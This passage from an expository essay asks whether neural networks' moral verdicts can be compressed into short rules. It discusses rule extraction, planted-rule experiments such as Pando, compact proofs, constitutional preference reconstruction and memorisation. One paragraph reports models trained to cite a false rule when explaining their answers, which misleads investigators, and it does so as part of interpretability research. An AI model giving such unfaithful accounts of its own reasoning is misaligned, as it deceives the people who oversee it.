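Researchers have applied decision trees and neural networks to this collection, but the clearest evidence of the difficulty comes from rules that look one move ahead. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) reports on networks built to play such endgames, which the researchers checked in every legal position. Across 144,508 positions, the network for king and queen against king never gave away its queen or allowed a stalemate it could have avoided.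 Although the rules were right about each move, they did not reliably produce checkmate in full games. Against an opponent that always chose the most awkward reply, the queen network kept its queen but could still reach the move limit without giving checkmate. The rook network failed to give checkmate in 99.43% of its 3,000 games.

### Searching for the smallest rule set

Even if the right vocabulary contains a short rule set, the researcher still has to find it. Once a method has listed every candidate rule that covers only acts the network calls wrong, it must choose the fewest that together cover all the wrong acts. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. No known method solves every instance without computing time that grows explosively with the size of the problem, and most experts believe that none exists. Vidal and Ferry point out that such problems can sometimes be solved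 in practice. Programs for one widely used class of them have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better computers. But they are not guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time on a given set of moral cases.

Most extraction methods therefore use greedy search, which can produce a long tail by itself. Suppose the network classifies 2,046 acts as wrong, and two non-overlapping rules cover 1,023 each. Those two rules are the ideal surrogate. But if another rule covers 1,024 of the acts, 512 from each half, greedy search picks it first because it covers one more act than either ideal rule. That leaves 511 acts in each half. If another rule covers 512 of these, 256 from each half, the search picks that next. If the candidates continue in this way, the search ends up with ten rules instead of two, each covering half as many new acts as the one before.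 On a plot, this looks just like a principle with rarer and rarer exceptions.

Greedy search is guaranteed by a standard theorem to use at most about 1 + ln n times the smallest possible number of rules, where n is the number of cases covered by the broadest rule and ln is the natural logarithm. If the broadest rule covers 1,024 cases, the factor is about 8. If greedy search then needed 4,000 rules, any exact set drawn from the same candidates would need at least about 500. Failing to find a short rule normally doesn't show that none exists, but a failed greedy search can sometimes rule out short rule sets in one vocabulary.

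Greedy tree-building has no such guarantee. On the parity rule, every question looks equally useless until only one consideration is left. Vidal and Ferry describe a compromise that searches the upper levels of the tree exactly and the lower levels greedily. That would solve the problem of the twins, where looking two questions ahead is enough, but not the problem with eleven considerations.

### Planting a rule and looking for it

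Researchers can measure how often extraction fails by training networks on rules they chose. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this with 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with about two billion weights. They trained each copy to answer yes or no according to a random decision tree, then tried to recover its behaviour.

The three kinds of question were whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, and whether a request to an AI system violated a policy. Each case had ten fields, such as the car's colour and price. A tree's depth, from 1 to 4, was the number of these fields it used, and a tree of depth 4 has sixteen end points. Every copy that Zhong and colleagues kept agreed with its tree on more than 95% of test cases, so a compact rule described each model's behaviour almost perfectly.

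The investigator, a second language model (GPT-5.1), received only ten randomly chosen cases with the model's decisions and wrote a rule meant to explain those decisions. The executor, a third model (GPT-4.1), applied that rule to 90 further cases. In some runs, the investigator also received the output of an interpretability tool, a program that examines a network's inner workings. The table shows the percentage of new decisions predicted correctly for models with no training in explaining themselves.

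| Information given | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 94.4 | 83.9 | 64.5 | 57.2 |
| Plus gradients (how strongly each field affects the answer) | 96.6 | 87.7 | 68.5 | 58.6 |
| Plus relevance patching (a refined form of gradients) | 96.6 | 90.4 | 70.9 | 60.8 |
| Plus logit lens (words read off from the inner layers) | 94.6 | 82.8 | 64.6 | 56.6 |
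| Plus sparse autoencoders (inner activity split into labelled features) | 94.1 | 81.3 | 65.9 | 58.0 |
| Plus circuit tracing (a map of links between such features) | 92.3 | 79.2 | 65.0 | 57.2 |

The two gradient methods improved the average by about three and five percentage points. The other tools made almost no difference or slightly reduced accuracy. At depth 4, every method was close to chance (50%). Someone who didn't know about the planted trees might have concluded that the models followed no compact rule.

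Zhong and colleagues also trained some of the models to explain their answers. When the explanations were honest, asking for them raised accuracy from 73.0%, using the ten decisions alone, to 81.8%. When the models had learned to cite a false rule about other fields, asking for explanations lowered accuracy slightly, from 75.0% to 73.1%. A moral network's explanations of its verdicts could therefore be the best available clue or a misleading one, and the investigator may not know whether to trust them.

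To find out why most of the tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that the tools gave to fields. The logit lens scores depended mainly on which field was being scored, and hardly at all on whether the tree used it. For relevance patching, whether the tree used the field explained more than half of the variation in scores. The weaker tools thus detected what the case was about but not what decided it. Similarly, finding that a moral network represents promises would not show that promises affect its verdicts.

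### How much can ten decisions reveal?

Much of the failure at depth 4 comes from too little data rather than from the tools. Ten yes-or-no decisions carry at most ten bits of information. Specifying which of ten fields a depth-1 tree uses and which answer means yes takes just over four bits, not counting the exact threshold for a numerical field. A depth-4 tree takes about 23 bits: 7.7 to choose four of the ten fields and about 15 to label the sixteen end points. Ten decisions therefore cannot identify one such tree by any method of analysis.

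A comparison by Zhong and colleagues confirms this. Their "tree vote" program used the fact that the answer was a tree of at most four levels. It generated 200,000 candidate trees, discarded any that disagreed with the ten decisions, and decided each new case by a vote of the rest. It had the right vocabulary and worked without a language model to guess the rule, yet it reached only 58.2% at depth 4.

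We can estimate how much a better tool could have helped by imagining one that reveals every question in a tree of depth 4 but not the answers at its end points. If the sixteen end points were equally common, ten random cases would reach 7.6 of them on average. The investigator would have to guess in cases that led to the others, so accuracy would be about 74%. Accuracy with no tool was 43 percentage points short of perfect, so this tool could gain about 17 points. At least 26 points would still be missing unless the tool also revealed answers or the investigator saw more cases. The shortage of observations therefore explains more of the failure than the weakness of the tools, but the tools were also weak, since the best one gained fewer than 4 points.

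Every method improved as Zhong and colleagues increased the number of observations from 3 to 50, and the gaps between methods narrowed. With only three decisions, relevance patching was about ten points ahead of using the decisions alone. They suggest that investigators should be able to choose which cases to ask about, as TREPAN does, because random cases often miss informative branches. An automated research agent spent about 25 hours testing 78 variants of the method but improved on relevance patching by only one or two points.

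Researchers who plot a curve for a moral network can usually query it on thousands of cases, so Pando's low scores don't indicate what fidelity they should expect. The experiment is more useful as a model for a check. Researchers could label the moral network's case descriptions with a known short rule, such as six out of eleven, and train a similar network on those labels. They could then extract rules from both networks with the same method and number of queries. If the planted rule also produces a long tail, the moral network's tail is no evidence that a short rule is absent. If the planted rule produces an early plateau at the ceiling and the moral network doesn't, the moral network probably follows no rule of that form, though it may follow a short rule of another form. Planting several kinds of rule would make the comparison more informative.

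### Explanations that come with a guarantee

Researchers who think they have found the rule inside a network can test it on more cases or try to prove that the network follows it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how long such a proof has to be. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of inputs. Inspection showed that the networks give far more attention to larger numbers and copy the one that receives the most.

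The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all of its nearly 17 million possible inputs. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and requires no understanding of the network. A shorter proof treats the network's parts separately and takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, but guarantees only 95.3% accuracy. Another proof relies more heavily on an explanation of how the network works. It takes about 2²¹ operations and guarantees 70.2%. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that writing shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees.

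The networks' accuracy did not depend on the length of the proof. The guarantee was weaker for short proofs because the explanation left out small irregularities in the weights, which Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. Working out the combined effect of these errors takes a longer proof, so a short proof has to allow for the most harmful combination possible. Plotting the guarantee against proof length therefore gives another rising curve, even though the network's task fits into a sentence ("return the largest number"). The extra length is needed to show how closely the network follows the rule, not to state the rule.

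*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for assessing explanations found by any other method, because such proofs reward both accuracy and simplicity. Gross and colleagues' approach works for any formally defined score, so for a moral network it could in principle guarantee a minimum level of agreement between the network and an extracted rule on every possible case, including untested ones. The proof would not have to show that the network's verdicts were right. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers have since extended the approach to modular addition and related tasks. They wrote those proofs by hand, and the difficulty of doing so is the main obstacle to using compact proofs on larger networks.

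## Can the curve flatten when there is no hidden rule?

A curve may rise quickly and then level off even when there is no compact rule, and mistaking this shape for a rule is as easy as missing a short rule because the curve has a long tail. The shape may come from the mix of cases, the way researchers described them or combined the judges' verdicts, or the network's preference for simple patterns. If a language model applies the rules, the model's own judgment may also determine most of the verdicts.

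### When most acts are permissible

Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 held-out acts as permissible and 100 as wrong. A surrogate that labels every act permissible makes no distinctions, yet its fidelity is 90%. If adding 300 rules raises fidelity to 96%, disagreements with the network fall from 100 to 40, a 60% reduction. On a chart that runs from 0 to 100%, this slow improvement looks almost level, and a hurried reader could mistake it for a plateau.

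Completeness, which gives a naive guess a score of zero, corrects for this. Another common correction is Cohen's kappa, which compares the surrogate with a random guesser who calls acts wrong just as often. If the network calls a share p of the acts wrong and the surrogate a share q, unrelated verdicts would match on a share

chance agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

and the corrected score is

kappa = (fidelity − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

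For "everything is permissible", q is 0, chance agreement is 90% and kappa is 0. A better surrogate might classify 60 acts as wrong, 50 of which the network also classifies as wrong. It disagrees with the network on the other 10 and on 50 acts that only the network classifies as wrong, so its fidelity is 94%. Chance agreement is 85.2%, which makes kappa 0.59. Reporting agreement separately for each kind of act also helps, since this surrogate matches the network on 98.9% of the permissible acts but only 50% of the wrong ones.

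A rule that uses a single feature can be surprisingly accurate, even when the base rate doesn't explain its accuracy. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, compared a program called 1R with C4, a leading tree-learning program of the time, on 16 data sets. For each feature, 1R builds a rule that predicts, for each value of the feature, the most common answer among the training cases with that value. It then keeps the rule with the fewest training errors. On average, these rules were 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4's trees, or 3.1 points without the two data sets on which they did worst. The table shows five of the data sets, with a last column calculated from Holte's figures.

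| Data set | Always give the most common answer | One feature (1R) | Tree (C4) | Share of the tree's gain achieved by one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 51.8% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 97% |
| Votes in Congress | 61.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% | 99% |
| Thyroid disease | 95.2% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 51% |
| Breast cancer | 70.3% | 68.7% | 72.0% | None |
| Chess endgame | 52.2% | 67.6% | 99.2% | 33% |

Most of the thyroid rule's 97.2% accuracy comes from the base rate, and the breast cancer rule did worse than always guessing the most common class. *In Defense of C4.5*, a reply to Holte, argued that the gap between the two programs was small in absolute terms but still significant. The thyroid data support this, since the 1.9-point gap is about half of the tree's improvement over the base rate.

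The mushrooms and the votes are different, because their early plateaus remain after the correction. In the voting data, the program has to predict a member of Congress's party from the member's votes, and a single vote is nearly always enough. A rule based on that vote is short and accurate, but the vote is a sign of party membership, not what membership consists in. When Holte deleted the most informative vote, the accuracy of the best single feature fell to 86.8%. A collection of moral cases could contain a similar sign. For instance, if the writers usually mentioned tears when the act was wrong, the curve would flatten after one rule about tears.

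### A small set of possible cases

Researchers often describe their cases with only a few named features. Nine yes-or-no features allow 2⁹ = 512 descriptions, which form 256 pairs whose members differ only in the ninth feature. A pair needs one rule with eight conditions if the network classifies both members as wrong, one rule with nine conditions if it classifies only one as wrong, and no rule otherwise. So 256 rules are always enough to reach the ceiling, whatever morality is like.

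The curve will usually flatten much sooner, because some descriptions are far more common than others. Suppose each of the nine features is independently present in one case out of ten. The 46 descriptions with at most two features present then account for 94.7% of all cases. Suppose also that a coin toss decides the verdict for each of the 512 descriptions, so that there is no rule to find. About 23 of the 46 common descriptions will get the verdict "wrong". A surrogate with 23 rules, one for each of these descriptions, will give the right verdict on all the common cases and about half of the rare ones, or roughly 97% of all cases. The next 200 or so rules together add only the remaining 3%.

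Testing on held-out cases doesn't reveal this, because the same descriptions recur in them. Counting bits does, if we compare the rules with a list of verdicts for the common descriptions. The 23 rules take nine bits each, or 207 bits in all. That is far fewer than the 10,000 bits needed to list every verdict, but more than the 46 bits needed to list one verdict for each common description. A researcher who reports a plateau should therefore also report how many distinct descriptions the cases contain and how common each one is.

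Particularists can object that choosing nine features removes the exceptions in advance. In Tsu's example, the colour of your shoelaces matters if you have promised someone to wear yellow ones. If no feature records promises about shoelaces, no such exception can appear in the curve. The loss shows up as a lower ceiling when the network reads full accounts and only the surrogate is limited to nine features. But if the network also receives only those features, the ceiling is 100% and the curve doesn't show that anything is missing.

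### Averaging over judges

Researchers often ask several people about each case and train the network on the majority verdict, which can be much more regular than any one person's verdicts. Suppose 25 judges start from the same simple rule, but each departs from it in a fifth of cases, independently of the others. The rule would then match the majority verdict in about 99.96% of cases, but each individual judge's verdict in only 80%.

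Whether this is misleading depends on why the judges depart from the rule. If they are careless or tired, averaging removes their mistakes and reveals what they were all aiming at. But if each judge has thought about the exceptions and stands by them, each judge's outlook may be as hard to codify as McDowell believes, even though the majority verdict can be stated in one sentence. In that case, the majority verdict represents nobody's outlook.

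Exceptions that most judges recognise will still appear in the averaged verdicts, so a plateau is some evidence against such exceptions. But if only three judges in ten notice an exception, the majority of a panel of 25 will miss it about 98% of the time, even if those three in ten are the most perceptive. Drawing a separate curve for each judge would show whether individual curves flatten too or only the averaged one does, but this requires many verdicts from each judge.

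### Networks that prefer simple functions

The network can also be simpler than the verdicts it learned from. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks that compute a yes-or-no answer from seven yes-or-no inputs. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 answers as a string and calculated how far a standard compression method could shorten it.

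They first set the weights at random 100 million times and recorded which functions the networks computed. The probability of getting a given function roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity. Since the number of functions doubles with each extra bit, the two effects nearly cancel. An untrained network is therefore about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one, although almost all functions are complex.

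Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the inputs until they got all 64 right, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any 64 training answers, and a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than chance on the rest. The networks did well when the target function was simple, and poorly when it was very complex. To check that the preference for simplicity was responsible, the researchers weakened it by using a particular type of neuron and widening the spread of the starting weights. The networks then made many more errors on simple targets. The researchers found a similar pattern in networks trained to recognise images of handwritten digits and everyday objects.

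With the usual strong preference for simple functions, the function that a network learned most often was typically simpler than the target. Suppose people's verdicts about promises follow a compact rule with many scattered exceptions. A network trained to zero error reproduces the exceptions in its training cases, but on new cases it will tend to follow the simpler pattern. An extraction method will then find a compact rule that closely matches the network on held-out cases. That rule accurately describes the network, but it leaves out the exceptions that people would make in those cases.

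The same experiments give a generalist some support. If networks do poorly on very complex functions, then a network that predicts people's verdicts on new cases has probably learned from fairly regular verdicts. Mingard and colleagues suggest a similar inference about nature from the success of networks in science. The inference is reasonable for most verdicts, but it provides little evidence about rare exceptions, since a network can miss all of them and still be accurate overall. The networks tested were also small, and the researchers expect that the training process gives models such as GPT-4 other biases that may matter as much.

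Researchers can test whether a network has smoothed away exceptions by collecting difficult cases and asking people for fresh verdicts on them. If exceptions make up 3% of ordinary cases, a network that ignores them all can still be 97% accurate. On a set of 200 cases, half of them exceptions, it would be only 50% accurate. If the network does well on the difficult cases and the short surrogate still matches it, the compact rule describes both the people's verdicts and the network's. If the network does well but the surrogate no longer matches it, the plateau came from easy cases. If both fail, the network has smoothed the exceptions away. The test needs someone who knows where exceptions are likely, and particularists should be good at this because they argue by inventing such cases.

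### Compressing preferences into principles

So far the rules have been lists of conditions that anyone could apply mechanically. Language models let researchers write surrogates in ordinary sentences instead. This removes the need for a fixed list of features but creates a new way for a curve to flatten.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses Constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and an AI model gives feedback that follows it. The reversed method starts with data in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers, and searches for the constitution of at most n principles that best enables a language model to reproduce those choices. Plotting agreement against n would give something close to a fidelity–complexity curve, but it would measure accuracy, because the target is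 people's choices rather than a network's verdicts.

Their program gives a language model one pair of answers at a time, along with the choice between them, and prompts it for principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the comparisons and records which answer, if either, the principle favours. The program discards principles that rarely apply or don't help, and keeps the n principles with the highest number of correct choices minus incorrect ones.

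Findeis and colleagues tried this on AlpacaEval, using 648 comparisons that were each judged by four people. They took the majority choice and broke ties at random. A language model given a constitution reproduced these choices about as well as one given no constitution and asked only for the best answer. The model's default preferences already matched most of those in the data. A curve for these data would therefore start at about its final height with no principles, and anyone who saw only the result with the constitution would wrongly attribute that result to the constitution.

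To find out whether the principles carried any information, the researchers reversed every choice, so that the model's own preferences worked against it. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one, so the principles did make a difference. But GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model, did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so whether a constitution captured the data depended on which model applied it.

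The problem with averaging appears here too. Findeis and colleagues wrote three-principle constitutions for two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each constitution helped the model predict its user's choices but transferred poorly to the other user. They had picked the two users because their preferences differed, and had only 9 and 12 choices from them, so the result illustrates the problem more than it measures it.

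### The same principles, different executors

A list of principles, or constitution, needs an executor to work out what each principle implies for a case and settle any conflicts. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much the decisions depend on the executor in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They used three collections of comparisons (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, which includes conversations about values and controversial topics) and six language models, making 18 configurations. In each configuration, a model proposed principles, judged which answer each principle favoured, and served as one of the executors. Each constitution had 30 principles.

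The first executor in the table is a language model that reads the whole constitution and picks an answer. The other four only combine the favoured answers the model has recorded for each principle. The majority vote counts every applicable principle equally, while the priority vote uses only the one with the best track record. The last two executors learn from training data how to combine the principles. The figures are average accuracies on held-out comparisons, with margins of error of about two to three percentage points.

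| Executor | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Many small trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote gave the same answer in 73.4% of comparisons. Chance alone would produce agreement half the time, so kappa is only about 0.47. Switching between the two methods changed more than a quarter of the verdicts, even though the constitution's wording stayed the same.

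The refined principles come from a procedure that drops weak candidates early and rewrites middling ones after showing the language model where they succeed and fail. Refinement raised the agreement between the two executors to 78.4% and brought the majority vote to within a percentage point of the language model. Clifford and colleagues infer that part of the language model's earlier lead came from making up for a poor list. When principles are vague or narrow, the model can decide which ones matter, add unwritten criteria and resolve conflicts by its own preferences, whereas a majority vote can only count the principles' votes.

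In their detailed results for DeepSeek v3.1 on AlpacaEval, at least half of the 30 original principles applied to none of the held-out comparisons, yet the language model reproduced 68.0% of the choices, compared with 61.7% for the majority vote. On PRISM, two constitutions with little in common did almost equally well (65.7% and 66.0%) when language models applied them. One recommended showing understanding of the user's concern and attending to relationships, while the other recommended practical cash-flow advice and more detailed cleaning steps. It seems more plausible that the models could already predict roughly what people like than that advice about cleaning explains two-thirds of people's choices in conversations on many subjects.

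Even the separate principles are less definite than they look. When two different models both marked an original principle as relevant to a comparison, they agreed on which answer it favoured only 72.2% of the time. When the researchers repeated the question to a single model, it gave the same verdict 80.5% of the time. Refining the principles hardly changed the agreement between models. This inconsistency also limits what the four mechanical executors can show, because they combine the principles transparently but depend on a language model to interpret each one.

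### Where the missing judgement comes from

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained chatbots on feedback from a model that had only one principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest chatbots became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in goals such as power, although more detailed constitutions still gave finer control over particular harms. The single principle leaves open what is good for people and whose good comes first when interests conflict. If we measured complexity by counting principles, a plateau after the first one could therefore make utilitarianism look better supported than it is. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares such constitutions with law, points out that the model fills in the principle's meaning from its training data, in a way that is hard to discern before deployment.

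Compression theory explains why the list can look sufficient. A language model is in effect a language with thousands of moral and practical distinctions built in, so the description of the verdicts is very short only if we leave out the model, which adds many gigabytes. Anyone applying the list without the model would have to supply the same judgement, which McDowell says nobody can write down.

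Another reason the number of principles is a poor measure of complexity is that some principles contain their own exceptions, like the rule about promises. Under one of the refined principles in Clifford and colleagues' study, the executor should prefer concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". A list of 30 principles may therefore contain far more than 30 rules.

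In an appendix, Clifford and colleagues plot the accuracy of the majority vote against the number of principles. Accuracy improved little after 20 to 30 principles, and on Chatbot Arena it then fell because weaker principles began to outvote better ones. A curve of the best result from any list up to each length could not fall, since the shorter list would be kept whenever a longer one did worse. The flattening therefore depends partly on the majority vote, and an executor that gave weak principles less weight might keep improving. The curve also flattens far below perfect agreement. An average accuracy of 64.6% is only 29% of the way from chance (50%) to 100%, so unless people's choices were very erratic, the lists leave out most of what guided them.

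These data record which of two chatbot answers someone preferred, and they are only partly about morality. Many of the principles concern length, layout or detail. For example, Findeis and colleagues found that preferring a numbered list matched the recorded choice in 73% of the AlpacaEval comparisons to which it applied. The experiments are good evidence about how constitutions and executors work together, but they don't show how compact people's moral verdicts are.

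### Checking a plateau

The most useful check is to test the rules on more varied cases. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that when a simple method appears to solve a long-unsolved problem, it most likely relies on a shortcut, a superficial feature that works only in the setting where the data came from. Held-out cases from the same collection can't reveal the shortcut, because it works on them too. Morality is as good an example as any of such a problem, since philosophers have long searched for a code. So a researcher who finds that the curve flattens at ten rules should test those rules, unchanged, on accounts by different writers, about different kinds of acts, described with features that the first collection lacked. A rule about tears would fail at once, while a rule about broken promises and lives saved might hold up. The more varied the cases, the harder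 it becomes to explain that rule's success as an accident of the first collection.

Correcting for chance takes almost no extra work, but it needs the right baseline. For mechanical rules, the baseline is the score from always guessing the same answer, or chance agreement. For principles that a language model applies, it is the same model's score without any principles. A second control would give the model a constitution of the same length taken from unrelated data. If the model scores as well with the unrelated constitution as with the real one, the real one explains nothing.

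Finally, the researcher can replace the language model with a transparent executor, such as a majority vote or a fixed order of priority, and have several different models or people interpret the individual principles. If fidelity stays high, it comes from the written rules. A drop is harder to interpret, because the language model may have been supplying judgement that the rules lack, or the transparent executor may be unable to combine good rules properly. Clifford and colleagues prove, for example, that a decision tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points to reproduce a majority vote over an odd number d of principles, which is 16,384 for 29 principles. A small tree would miss this rule, as it would the six-of-eleven rule, so it's worth trying more than one transparent executor before concluding that the short list was insufficient.

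## Does a long tail show real exceptions, rare cases or noise?

A long tail may remain even after a researcher has tried several rule vocabularies. Suppose a network judges accounts of broken promises, and each new rule after the first hundred still adds a little fidelity. These later rules capture something about the network's verdicts, but it could be any of four things.

A curve may have a long tail because the verdicts follow many rules, most of which rarely apply, such as a rule about promises to people who have since died. The people who supplied the verdicts may also have made errors, and the network may have memorised some of those errors and now repeat them in similar cases. Or a consideration that normally makes no difference may start to matter in a new context. Particularists mean only this last possibility. Rare rules, errors and memorised errors could all occur even if morality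 had a complete and finite code.

### Rules that rarely apply

A judge might follow an endless list of unrelated rules, numbered from most to least often needed, with exactly one rule settling each case. Suppose the chance that a case needs rule i is proportional to 1/i². These terms sum to about 1.645, and the sum of those after the hundredth is about 0.00995, so the first 100 rules leave 0.00995/1.645, or 0.6%, of cases unsettled. If the chance is proportional to 1/i^1.2 instead, the two sums are about 5.59 and 1.99, and the first 100 rules leave 36% unsettled.

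| Rules found | Unsettled if proportional to 1/i² | Unsettled if proportional to 1/i^1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 22% |
| 10,000 | 0.006% | 14% |

Both lists contain the same endless supply of rules and differ only in how often each case occurs. The first list would give a curve that seems to flatten at its ceiling, while the second would give a very long tail. Reducing the unsettled share to 0.6% on the second list would take about 70 billion rules. A surrogate would get some of the unsettled cases right by luck, so its fidelity would be a little higher than the table implies.

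A long tail is just as compatible with a finite code. If the second list stopped at rule 100,000, it would be a complete codification, but its first 100 rules would still leave 29% of cases unsettled.

The frequencies depend partly on where the cases came from. Deathbed promises are much rarer in letters to an advice column than in philosophy papers. A researcher who can sort the cases into kinds can remove this effect by sampling every kind equally often. In the imagined example, each rule would then add the same amount of fidelity, so the curve would be a straight line whose length showed how many rules there were.

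Some kinds of case will not turn up in a random sample. If an exception occurs in a share p of cases, the chance that it appears in none of n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. So an exception that is absent from 1,000 random cases may still occur in up to about three in every thousand. Finding none in 10,000 cases lowers this limit to about three in ten thousand.

That limit applies to a single kind of exception, and hundreds of kinds could each fall below it. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate their combined frequency. The chance that the next case will be of a new kind is roughly the share of cases in the sample that are the only one of their kind. If 50 cases out of 1,000 are the only one of their kind, about 5% of future cases from the same source will be of kinds not in the sample.

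### Asking people the same question again

No code can match people's verdicts more closely than people match their own verdicts when asked again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) asked the same participants more than once about dilemmas that involved sacrificing some people to save others, and 8–20% reversed their answer on whether the person in the story should make the sacrifice. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), who report this result in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran a longer test with choices about kidney transplants.

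Boerstler and colleagues showed participants two fictional patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, the hours they could work after the transplant and obesity. Each participant had up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 choices per session. Six pairs of patients appeared repeatedly, three of them easy to choose between and three hard. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats harder to notice. They analysed 19 participants in the first study and 52 in the second, after excluding those who had answered fewer than half of the questions.

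Stability here is the share of a participant's answers that matched that participant's more frequent choice, so it can't be lower than 50%. Average stability was at least 99% for every easy pair. For the hard pairs it was 90–95% in the first study and 86–88% in the second. These figures understate how often two answers would differ. Someone who chooses patient A in eight sessions out of ten is 80% stable, but two of their answers picked at random will differ more than a third of the time. Based on the averages and spreads in the second study, two answers to the same hard question would differ roughly one time in five.

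Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. On the hard pairs, people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 for one pair). Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, and found that people changed their answers more often when the two patients' weighted totals were close. Some participants may have been indifferent between the patients, in which case changing their answer was not a mistake. The samples were small and mostly American, and the kidney allocations were hypothetical.

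Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to each session separately and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, and models of different people agreed on 73.4%. They also invented a perfectly consistent judge who followed five rules in a fixed order, starting with the longer wait and then the larger number of elderly dependents. Models fitted to this judge's sessions agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. More than half of the apparent inconsistency would therefore have appeared even if people had followed five fixed rules, because a single session contains too few choices to identify the rules.

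If a researcher compares extracted rules directly with people's verdicts, random slips in those verdicts lower the maximum fidelity the rules can reach. They do not create a long tail on held-out cases, and neither do other exceptions without a pattern. If fidelity on held-out cases keeps rising as the rules become more complex, the rise needs another explanation.

### What networks memorise

A surrogate imitates the network, so people's labelling mistakes affect its fidelity only if the network has learned them. Suppose a tired annotator mistakenly labels returning a borrowed umbrella a day late as "wrong", and no other training case mentions an umbrella. If the network memorises this label, it may also judge other late umbrella returns "wrong", and the surrogate will then need a rule about umbrellas to match it. Testing the surrogate on held-out cases won't expose the mistake, because the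 network treats new umbrella cases the same way.

Networks often memorise the labels of unusual training examples, including incorrect labels. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a learner must do this to be accurate. He defines a label as memorised if the learner gives it after training on all the data, but probably would not if that example were left out.

He starts by observing that a class such as "bird" contains many small groups, for example one species photographed from below. In real data a few groups are common and a great many are rare, so a large training set contains many groups with only one member. Memorising that member is useless if its group is so rare that the learner will never meet it again, but it helps with later members if the group makes up about 1/n of all cases, where n is the number of training examples. The learner cannot tell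 from a single example which kind of group it comes from. Since groups of the useful size are together quite common, the best policy is to memorise all the lone examples. This includes mislabelled ones, provided the label the learner sees is still more likely to be right than any other. If a mislabelled example comes from a well-represented group, the learner can instead work out the correct label from the rest of the group.

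Feldman gives a numerical example with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 groups, where the i-th group's frequency is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their group. By the Turing–Good estimate, about 17% of new cases will therefore belong to groups the learner has never seen. With ten equally common classes to guess from, even the best learner gets about 15% of all new cases wrong. A learner that does not memorise lone examples has an error rate about seven percentage points higher.

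In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for this effect in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the networks trained on a given photograph with those that were not. For about 32% of the training photographs, training on the photograph raised the chance of labelling it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Some of these photographs were unusual and others were mislabelled. Removing them all from the training data reduced accuracy on new photographs by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. They also found 1,298 test photographs whose classification depended heavily on exactly one training photograph, usually one that looked similar.

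These results support Feldman's account for images, although *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that memorising errors can reduce accuracy when there are many of them. Later work has tried to remove or prevent memorisation. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) reserved some neurons for individual training examples and switched them off after training. The network's accuracy at reproducing the wrong labels of mislabelled images fell from 99% to 3%, while its accuracy on correctly labelled images changed little. But the correctly labelled images it now got wrong were unusual or ambiguous. Similarly, *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 examples when memorisation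 was suppressed during training. Results for larger classes were mixed.

If the same held for moral verdicts, a method that removed a network's memorised errors would also remove its rare exceptions. The shorter tail would then look like evidence for a compact code, even though the researcher had removed the exceptions that counted against one.

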